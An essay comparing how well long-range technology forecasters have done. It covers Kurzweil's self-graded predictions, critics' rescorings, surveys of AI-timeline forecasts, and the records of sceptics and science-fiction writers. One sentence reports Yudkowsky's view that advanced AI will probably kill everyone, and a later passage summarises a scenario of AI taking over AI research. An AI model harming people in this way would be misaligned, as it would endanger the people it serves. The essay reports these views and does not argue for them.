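Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". This is the third of five predictions that open his review of his own record. The table compares his grades with those under a strict reading, which requires every part of a prediction to be true.

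| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| People mainly use portable computers | Correct | Right |
| Portable computers are much lighter and thinner than in 1999 | Correct | Right |
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes, and are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | Correct | Wrong, because of the second half |
| Computers with high-resolution displays range from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books | Essentially correct | Wrong, because rings and pins had no such displays |
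| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Essentially correct | Wrong |
| Hits | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Kurzweil supports the clothing prediction with music players worn on sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear, and computers in hearing aids. He also cites jackets, vests and trousers with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. A phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket in any ordinary sense, but some of his examples fit better. Adidas had sold a running shoe with a processor in the sole that adjusted its firmness, and O'Neill made a jacket with a satellite navigation unit in the sleeve. A strict reader could still object that very few people wore these products.

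To reach a dozen computers, Kurzweil imagines someone at a desk with six devices: a phone, a camera, a music player, a wireless headset, a notebook computer and a printer. He gets "close to a dozen" by pointing out that many of these contain more than one computer, and he expects multi-core processors to take the total past twelve. Few people in 1999 would have counted a desktop machine with a two-core processor as two computers.

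A third result comes from splitting the compound claim in two. "Many sizes and shapes" is then a hit and "embedded in clothing and jewellery" a miss, so the passage scores three out of six. The same passage can therefore score 100%, 50% or 40%, even if everyone agrees on what was on sale in 2009.

Luu graded a shortened version of the fourth prediction, in which people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He accepted only the book-sized computers, and marked the prediction wrong because the list used "and" rather than "or".

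### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil complains that his critics pick out his failures. One commentator listed eight of his 147 predictions, five false and three accurate. Kurzweil is right that eight hand-picked examples are almost no evidence of a hit rate. He responded by publishing every prediction with his reasons for each grade, which lets people check his grading.

Kurzweil also complains that critics read him too literally, using the product categories of a later decade. In the 1990s a "personal computer" meant a desktop machine or a heavy laptop. By 2009 a smartphone was both personal and a computer, though shops didn't sell it under that name. A critic who refuses to count it misses the point of the prediction. Armstrong's instructions support Kurzweil here, because they define a good prediction as one that a person in 1999 could have used to make a profit. Someone who read the book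 and prepared for small, connected, portable computers would have done well.

Kurzweil interprets his predictions loosely mainly when it helps him. When critics said that eyeglass displays had not arrived, he answered that a few existed and that he had never said they would be common. But he had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he accepted a niche product as common. Rennie complains in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil rejects literal readings from his critics, then relies on his exact wording to save a prediction.

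Kurzweil's account of the chips also changed. In January 2010 he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In the longer review he limited this claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He also quoted a market forecast that chips using one of the main stacking methods would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Judging by that forecast, three-dimensional chips were probably uncommon in 2009.

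Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translated speech. He says none was on sale in June 2009 but several apps were popular by December, and he admits that how common they were is debatable. He seems to call a technology common once people can buy it, while most readers would expect many people to be using it. Luu added that the translations were still very poor, so a judge also has to decide how well a device must work before it counts.

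The prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards is harder to settle. Kurzweil counts music players and cameras, but he also says the full passage was about devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. Most cameras and music players of 2009 did none of these things, so his clarification rules out much of his evidence. He could still be right about phones if a number pad doesn't count as a keyboard, since most phones had a number pad rather than a full keyboard.

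### Three years late or eight times too slow

In the 1990s Kurzweil expected the fastest supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building Sequoia, a machine of that speed that would begin operating in 2012.

Kurzweil himself said Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the best machine then running. If speeds double every year, an eightfold shortfall equals a three-year delay (2³ = 8). The critic measured the error in speed, while Kurzweil measured it in time. Time is a reasonable measure for something that grows exponentially, but a laboratory that needed 20 quadrillion calculations per second in 2009 could not have bought a machine that fast.

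Kurzweil uses a film he was making to argue more broadly for counting near misses. In the film, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029, so Mitchell Kapor wins his bet with Kurzweil, but it passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct. Kapor never argued that the right date was 2033, and Kurzweil believes critics like him expect such a machine to take centuries, if it comes at all.

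This is a good argument about which of two people understood the future better, but a weaker reason to count a late prediction as a hit. Kurzweil's books give dates, and he says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. Part of his score also rested on predictions that had not yet come true, because his "essentially correct" grade in 2010 relied on events he expected in the next year or two.

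### Why Luu's score is so low

The lowest score, 7%, and the highest, 94%, cover different sets of predictions. Luu's Wikipedia list included forecasts from Kurzweil's 1990 book, such as driverless cars and powered legs for paraplegics early in the 21st century. It also included many predictions for 2019, the year whose predictions Armstrong's volunteers judged much more harshly. The list left out some notable predictions, both correct and incorrect, including the computer chess victory and the claim that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019.

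Luu also declined to rate some predictions that Kurzweil would count among his best, including one that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Luu called this technically true but considered peak speed too crude a measure of a computer to be worth grading. Since Kurzweil's method works best for the price of computing, Luu probably excluded some hits. He allowed that a reader could include a few of the predictions he had left out, which would give a score of 7 out of 62, or 11%, still far below every other score.

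Most of the remaining difference comes from how strictly each assessor judged the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing by 2009 as computer components became wireless. Armstrong rated this weakly true, even though his own office was full of cables. Luu rated it false and said it remained false in 2022.

The score also depends on what an assessor counts as a prediction. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that a new class of cancer drugs would help to reduce the disease. In an imaginary conversation elsewhere in the book, a woman from the future tells him that bio-engineered treatments, particularly those drugs, have ended most cancers as a major cause of death, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. Rennie accuses him of having it both ways. An assessor who grades only the main text has a modest forecast to score. If the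 conversation is included, the forecast is either badly wrong or, if Kurzweil's reply is taken at face value, not a forecast at all.

Luu had a different objection to Armstrong's figure of 12% true for 2019. It is a share of all the individual judgements, not of the statements. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came close enough to 1 to round to "true", which is about 3%. But averaging moves almost everything towards the middle. If eight of ten judges call a statement true and two call it false, its average is

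(8 × 1 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10 = 1.8,

which rounds to "weakly true". By the same method, only 32 of the 105 statements round to "false", or 30%, compared with 52% of the individual judgements. Averaging therefore removes many of the worst failures along with the successes.

Luu also thought the totals meant little because volunteers could skip statements. This is a reasonable worry about the 2009 exercise, where one volunteer made almost a third of the judgements, although Armstrong got nearly the same percentages when he weighted each volunteer equally. The problem matters less for 2019, because the 34 volunteers made 86% of the judgements they could have made.

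### The 2019 predictions by field

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to judge the predictions by what was true in that year, ignoring the effects of covid, which had just changed how people worked and studied. Armstrong then published each statement's average rating in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*. The table shows the statements that stood out for accuracy, failure or disagreement.

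| Field | Statement about 2019 | The volunteers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual presence | Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays at the eyes | False, unanimously |
| Artificial touch | Surroundings that a user can feel all over the body are widely available and fully convincing | False, unanimously |
| Society | The human underclass is still an issue | The truest of all (average 1.3) |
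| Privacy | People protect themselves with near-unbreakable encryption, but databases record almost every move they make | True (average 1.4) |
| Education | Students rarely have a problem because they lack a computer | The most divided (standard deviation 1.7) |
| Computer memory | Electronic devices have fully replaced spinning disks | Almost as divided (1.6) |
| Brain science | People now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions | The most "cannot decide" answers |

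Five statements, all about virtual presence or touch, were rejected by every volunteer who judged them. Two are in the table. In the other three, Kurzweil wrote that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically in the room, that artificial touch was popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people often preferred it even when a human partner was nearby.

These five misses are closely related. If nobody has built convincing artificial touch, nobody can prefer it to the real thing, so one mistaken forecast about a technology makes several statements false. Counting the five as a single miss would only lower the share of "false" judgements from 52% to about 50%.

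Kurzweil's predictions about materials and machines also did badly. He expected circuits made of three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but chip makers still used silicon. He also wrongly predicted that by then computers would do most of the driving, household robots would be everywhere, and life expectancy would pass 100.

Kurzweil's predictions about software did better. By 2019 people could dictate to their phones, get live captions for speech and translate simple conversations. One reader who had followed both exercises noted that much of this had become good only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted it from the progress of speech and translation programs at the time. He thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software. Kurzweil also predicted wide use of large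 neural networks, an unfashionable idea in 1999. But he paired them with genetic algorithms, programs that improve by imitating evolution, which never became nearly as important, and Luu marked the whole prediction wrong.

Most of Kurzweil's failed hardware predictions were about particular devices and materials, which his charts of computing prices don't cover. This helps explain the split between software and hardware, which is otherwise surprising because his method starts from hardware. Critics had already objected that the charts don't cover nanorobots.

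The fields are only rough categories. A reader who searched the 2019 judgements statistically for a single hidden pattern found that the strongest one accounted for only 14% of the variation. The two most accurate statements are also about things that already existed in 1999. Armstrong defends the one about the underclass, arguing that many people at the time expected utopian changes, and he considers the one about encryption and databases far from trivial.

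Some predictions failed for reasons that had little to do with technology. Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. That was false in 2019 but became true for many people in 2020 because of the pandemic. Video calls had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. Computing trends can help predict when remote meetings will become practical, but not whether people will want them.

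### Minitel and the missing baseline

None of these percentages measures how much better Kurzweil did than a well-informed person would have. His admirers often cite his 1990 forecast that, early in the 21st century, portable computers would connect wirelessly to international networks of libraries, databases and information services. Only about two million people had internet access in 1990, so the forecast looks remarkable.

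Rennie answers in IEEE Spectrum that "you just needed to be French" to see a networked society in 1990. In 1981, France began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, an online service. By 1987, the French were using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers, buy train tickets and talk to strangers. In the United States, about 40 online services had a total of 750,000 customers. Novels and films, including William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), had also made networked societies familiar.

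This shows that the idea was not original, but the baseline also depends on how likely it seemed to an informed person in 1990 that Americans would take up online services. Rennie's main source on this point, a 1987 *New York Times* article, opened by reporting that the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. Someone who relied on that article would have bet against Kurzweil. Kurzweil also expected the computers to be portable and wireless, whereas a Minitel terminal sat beside the telephone. He therefore deserves some credit for the forecast, though less than his admirers give him.

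Rennie has a better example in a talk Kurzweil gave in 2005, in which he predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2010. They would be small enough to fit in people's clothes and surroundings, and images would go straight to the retina. This was literally false. The prediction could be read loosely to mean that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did, but that had largely come true before he made it, since smartphones such as the BlackBerry and the Treo had been on sale since 2002.

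The same thing happens with many of the graded predictions. A looser reading makes a prediction more likely to come true, and it also makes the prediction easier for anyone else to get right. A standard way to allow for this is to ask how much of the available room for improvement a forecaster used. If h is the hit rate and b is the baseline, then

skill = (h − b) ÷ (1 − b).

A higher hit rate can reflect less skill, if skill is measured as the gain over an informed contemporary's score divided by the largest possible gain. The baselines in this example are invented. If a strict assessor gave Kurzweil 42% and would have given the contemporary 30%, his skill would be 0.12 ÷ 0.70, or 17%. If a lenient assessor gave him 86% and would have given the contemporary 85%, his skill would be only 7%.

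The volunteers' judgements allow a crude comparison between Kurzweil and a hypothetical sceptic who denied everything in the book in 1999. For 2009, the sceptic would have been right in 46% of the judgements and Kurzweil in 42%. For 2019, the figures would have been 67% and 24%. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, because a detailed claim can be false in many ways and true in only a few, and because denying every claim gives no guidance on what to prepare for. It does show that agreeing with everything he wrote was a worse policy than rejecting it all, especially over twenty years.

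Armstrong thinks even the 30% from the Youtopia volunteers is much better than chance. When readers asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to give a base rate. Another reader thought random guesses would be the wrong comparison and preferred to compare Kurzweil's performance with how well the reader would have done.

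One reader suggested comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future psychically and published a book of dated predictions in 1998. McMoneagle wrote that an average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory. New machines that year commonly had at least eight times as much, and anyone who had extended the trend in memory prices would have come much closer. That is some evidence for Kurzweil's method of extending trends, although a psychic's predictions are an easy standard to beat.

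A fairer test would use people who read Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 and wrote down which ones they believed. One reader remembered doing this in the margins of the book in high school. Another reader proposed giving some judges the opposite of each prediction, without telling them which version was Kurzweil's. If judges tended to call both versions true, that would show how much of his score came from vague wording.

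Armstrong concluded in 2013 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. After the much worse results for 2019, Armstrong still suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have done a lot worse, and he praised Kurzweil for attaching dates to his. Armstrong is probably right about most people, since few would have mentioned encryption or neural networks at all. But Kurzweil offers his forecasts to investors and inventors who need to time a product. They could have asked an engineer in the field instead, and none of these scorings includes an engineer's predictions from 1999 for comparison.

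## How other advocates, sceptics and long-range forecasters have fared

Nobody has scored an engineer's predictions from 1999 alongside Kurzweil's, but many other people have predicted dates for AI and other technologies. If they did no better than he did, his misses may be due more to the difficulty of long-range forecasting than to his own judgment.

### Dates from other advocates

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
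|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a machine fools 30% of questioners for five minutes | Late, by 14 to 25 years depending on which test counts |
| I. J. Good, mid-1960s | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2001 | Failed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A computer as powerful as a brain costs $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030 | Both came true early, by his estimate of the brain |
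| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years; surprised if it comes after 2030 | First date passed in 2023; second still open |
| Hans Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized household robots by 2010; robots with human intelligence by 2040 | First failed; second still open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, about 2001 | His own institute's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020 | Failed |
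| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, with an average estimate of 2028 | Open |

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast hardware and robots separately, and his hardware forecast fared much better. In his book *Mind Children* he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations per second. Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2020 a $500 games console could match it on less precise arithmetic. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 1999 that by 2010 robots as big as people would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. The robot people could buy in 2010 was a small, disc-shaped vacuum cleaner.

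Yudkowsky is now known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Around 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would exceed human intelligence, probably in 2008 or 2010. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI instead of a single date. At the end of 2011 he put the most likely year at 2025 and the mean at 2028. If the distribution starts at the end of 2011, it implies roughly a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2030, so its absence in 2028 would not prove him wrong. In 2023 he still gave even odds of it arriving by 2028.

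Legg has said that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so his agreement with Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is weaker evidence than it would be if he had reached his date independently.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

A handful of famous names is a poor sample. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger one, compiled by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 that gave a date for something like human-level AI.

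Armstrong, who later ran the volunteer scoring of Kurzweil, reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint of any range, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He did not adjust the dates for whether a prediction concerned partial AI or superintelligence, because the database held roughly equal numbers of each.

The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common horizon was 16 to 25 years ahead, in 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the research seem relevant but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the pattern among experts only weak evidence for this explanation.

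Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* adds that the public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. MIRI added a warning to the 2012 paper in 2017.

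In the corrected data, people working on artificial general intelligence appear to be more optimistic than other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who make public predictions also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. This suggests that those who expect AI soon are more likely to write about it, so a collection of published predictions makes the field look more optimistic than it is.

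In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists when they expected human-level AI, and most seem to have thought it would not arrive by 2014. They were right, while the few people who had published dates before 1980 were too early. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted Michie's whole survey as one prediction.

They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had much the same spread of horizons as the rest, and took this as a warning that newer predictions might share the same faults. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many long-range predictions could not yet have failed. One made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was less than 22 years.

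Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that practice every day, but someone predicting human-level AI may never learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", or steady work by many people, from insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend to human-level AI therefore has to show that no new insight is needed, and many of the forecasters they read did not.

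### Predicting AI just in time

Kevin Kelly, whose criticism of the "knee" in Kurzweil's curve appeared earlier, also named the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at about the latest date they could still benefit from it. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had listed colleagues at MIT who publicly predicted mind uploading, and found that the predicted dates fell around their seventieth birthdays.

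Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the fifty years around that point, 20% would have fallen within the same range.

A second test is whether older forecasters predict shorter waits. If the law held, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict a wait of fifty years, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation would predict twenty. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

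Both results count against the strict version of the law, but they don't refute the looser suspicion that people like to predict AI within their own lifetimes. Someone aged 40 who predicts AI in twenty years will probably still be alive then, yet that prediction counts against the strict version.

Kurzweil's own dates only partly fit the idea that forecasters choose dates they could live to see. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. In 2025 he forecast longevity escape velocity by about 2032, within the roughly ten years that an average American man of his age could expect to live. But in 2001, when he was 53, he expected it by 2011, far earlier than he needed it. Even if his dates fit perfectly, that would show only that he had a motive, which isn't evidence that they are wrong.

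### The sceptics' scorecards

Sceptics have sometimes done much better than the experts they criticised. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, with the later criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The Dartmouth organisers hoped for significant progress in a single summer. They were leading scientists and Dreyfus was an outsider, so by any reasonable measure they deserved more trust, but Dreyfus was far more accurate about how hard the work would be. He was wrong to be scornful of chess programs, though, and one beat him in 1967.

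The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others would happen "by" a given year or not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050.

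In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his own predictions had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

Brooks settled seven more predictions, some before their dates, in his latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026. He had predicted that six developments would not happen before 2027 or 2028, including driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities and robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed. He counts all six predictions as correct. The seventh prediction, that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, failed. He has 19 predictions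 left.

That split matters when comparing Brooks with Kurzweil. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if the thing arrives late or never, so someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside most of the items would also have scored well. Brooks's record shows that the enthusiasts of 2018 were far too hopeful about robots and cars, but it is much weaker evidence that he can tell when something will arrive.

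Brooks's grades also depend on how he reads his own words. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling it. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could mark the prediction wrong.

Driverless taxis raise the same problem. Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, now offers very nearly that in San Francisco. Brooks leaves the prediction open because remote staff can instruct a Waymo car when its software can't handle a situation, which he thinks falls short of the driverless service that companies promised. He relaxed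 this standard for his prediction about 50 cities, where counting Waymo made no difference to his score. Kurzweil's critics complain about this kind of flexibility.

Gary Marcus, who disputes that today's best AI is generally intelligent, also grades his own predictions. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. The first prediction on his new list is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in any one year, someone who predicted "not this year" every year would usually be right, but would be wrong in the year it arrived.

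### Experts who were too slow and a scenario that was too fast

Forecasts of AI test results are easier to grade, and recent ones have often been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. The institute has since concluded from newer test results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

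One missed forecast would be weak evidence, since events given a 9% chance do happen. But repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to move the institute's late dates for AGI somewhat earlier, though forecasting test results is a narrower task than forecasting when AI could do all mainly non-physical work.

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and by July 2026 their estimate was nearer 75%.

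A percentage of the predicted pace differs from a hit rate. Suppose a scenario has a test score rising from 40 to 80 in a year, but the score reaches only 66. The prediction is wrong on a strict reading, but progress ran at 26 ÷ 40, or 65%, of the predicted pace.

The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress held steady at 65% of the predicted pace, this would take

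23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months,

which gives a date around March 2028. At 75% it would take about 31 months, until late 2027. So far, then, the authors' error is worth about a year at most on that milestone, much less than the decades by which many earlier AI forecasts missed.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the grades cover the easier part of the scenario. Its first year mostly continued existing trends, while the later months assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If that speedup is weaker than the authors expect, the delay will grow well beyond a year.

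### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

AI forecasts make up only a small part of the record. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed these forecasts in 2002, and Muehlhauser (2016) describes Albright's method and results in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

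Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast independently from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what its authors had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The following table lists the four best-rated and four worst-rated forecasts, with what existed when Kahn and Wiener wrote.

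| Forecast for 2000 | Rating | What existed in 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide | Among the best | Communications satellites and undersea telephone cables |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Among the best | Mainframe computers in large companies |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Among the best | Satellites that relayed television between ground stations |
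| Many uses for lasers | Among the best | Working lasers, since 1960 |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Among the worst | Cooling of patients during some operations |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Among the worst | No method |
| Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and power | Among the worst | Test explosions, including one that dug a huge crater in Nevada |
| Cheap, reasonably effective missile defence from the ground | Among the worst | Experimental interceptor missiles |

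All four of the best forecasts needed existing technology to become cheaper or more widespread. Long hibernation needed a method nobody had, which fits the critics' objection to nanorobots. But the nuclear explosives proposed for digging canals already worked in 1967, and the idea failed because of fallout and public opposition, so a working device didn't guarantee success. We can't tell from eight extreme cases how much difference it makes when a technology doesn't yet exist.

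Computing did better partly because its components kept getting cheaper for decades, which fits Kurzweil's theory, although this didn't help him predict particular devices for 2019. The computing forecasts may also have been easier. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline for judging how hard they were to predict.

Kahn and Wiener were probably very overconfident. They wrote that they would agree with about 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations, which might mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser argues that they meant something stronger, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations and gave these odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances of roughly 17% to 83%. If they thought each of the first 100 was likelier than that, they must have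 given each one more than an 83% chance. At least 83 should then have come true, but only about 45 did.

### Karnofsky on three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drew a more hopeful lesson from past forecasts. He had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and critics had answered that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he responded by examining the records of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, to avoid the charge that he had selected people for having guessed right.

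He worked with Arb Research, which collected 475 files of the three men's essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. Its researchers extracted the predictions and had people judge whether each had come true. They also rated how far each prediction departed from what informed people thought at the time. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Right, counting those cases as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
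|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 23 of 66 (35%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 19 of 67 (28%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein wrote in one place that doctors would conquer the common cold and in another that they would probably still be looking for a cure.

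Karnofsky concluded that the three writers were mediocre as a group but far from clueless. He thought people forecasting AI today should do better, since they spend thousands of hours on the evidence and state probabilities, whereas the writers mostly guessed. He argued that even if AI forecasts were only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's, they would be reason enough to take the possibility seriously.

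His figures also show a pattern that he doesn't discuss. All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture, which suggests that those effects are harder to predict. Asimov got 73% of his purely technical predictions right and 32% of the others, Clarke 51% and 40%, and Heinlein 41% and 19%.

However, the record provides little evidence about timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date. For those, Arb usually filled in the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were technical, difficult and clearly dated. The judges could mark 18 of them right or wrong, and 11 of those were right.

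### Luu's objections

Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up, arguing that near misses should count as misses rather than be left out of the total. The middle column of the table allows for this as strictly as possible by counting even ambiguous cases as wrong, which lowers the scores by 3 to 10 percentage points.

Luu's objection to the predictions themselves is more damaging. Arb had marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it consisted of questions about whether computers might make professional sport too predictable. Another said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" find its fullest use, which would be true whatever happened. A third said the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would have refused to score the first two, and he also left out predictions that an existing trend would grow somewhat. Removing such passages could lower the hit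 rates considerably, though he didn't publish a new total. He accepted that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he had graded himself.

Luu also doubted that modern AI forecasts are as rigorous as they look. One of Karnofsky's main sources was a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that estimated how much computing AI would need to transform the economy, and used that to estimate when it would do so. According to Luu, the model gives a 34% chance of this happening by 2100 if computing gets no cheaper after 2025, and an 88% chance if computing becomes free. The result therefore depends heavily on one forecast of hardware prices, which he said came from someone without deep expertise in chips.

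That is a fair criticism of the model's precision. But Luu suspected that Karnofsky's errors all leaned towards exciting conclusions, and the model's date may instead have been too late. Its middle estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own to about 2040 after AI improved faster than she had expected.

Karnofsky and Luu are partly arguing about different claims. Karnofsky only needs forecasts of this kind to come true often enough to deserve attention, and even a 30% hit rate would support preparing for something important. Luu is asking whether anyone should trust the forecasts, which a 30% hit rate gives little reason to do. Neither can use the average success rate of forecasts about satellites, phones and hovering cars to work out how likely a particular forecast about AI is to come true.

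### Futurists and specialists

In his larger project, Luu tried to find out which kinds of people predict well. He took futurists from a list on Wikipedia, graded those whose predictions were clear enough, and compared them with people who had inside knowledge of a field.

| Forecaster | Background | Luu's score |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | Physicist and popular-science writer | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | 7% |
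| Patrick Dixon | Business futurist | 10% |
| Steve Yegge | Software engineer | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan | Economist who bets on his predictions | 100%, by Caplan's own count |

He also praised Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold described how the internet would change computing, though the memos included too few dates for him to score them. In his view, the good forecasters understood their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

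Dixon's 1998 prediction about telephones failed even though he had the price trend roughly right. He saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. Kaku also named trends, and he had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book, but this access to experts didn't prevent errors in his forecasts.

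Pessimists made similar mistakes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". Luu took a quick, informal look and thought well-known pessimists had been no more accurate than optimists.

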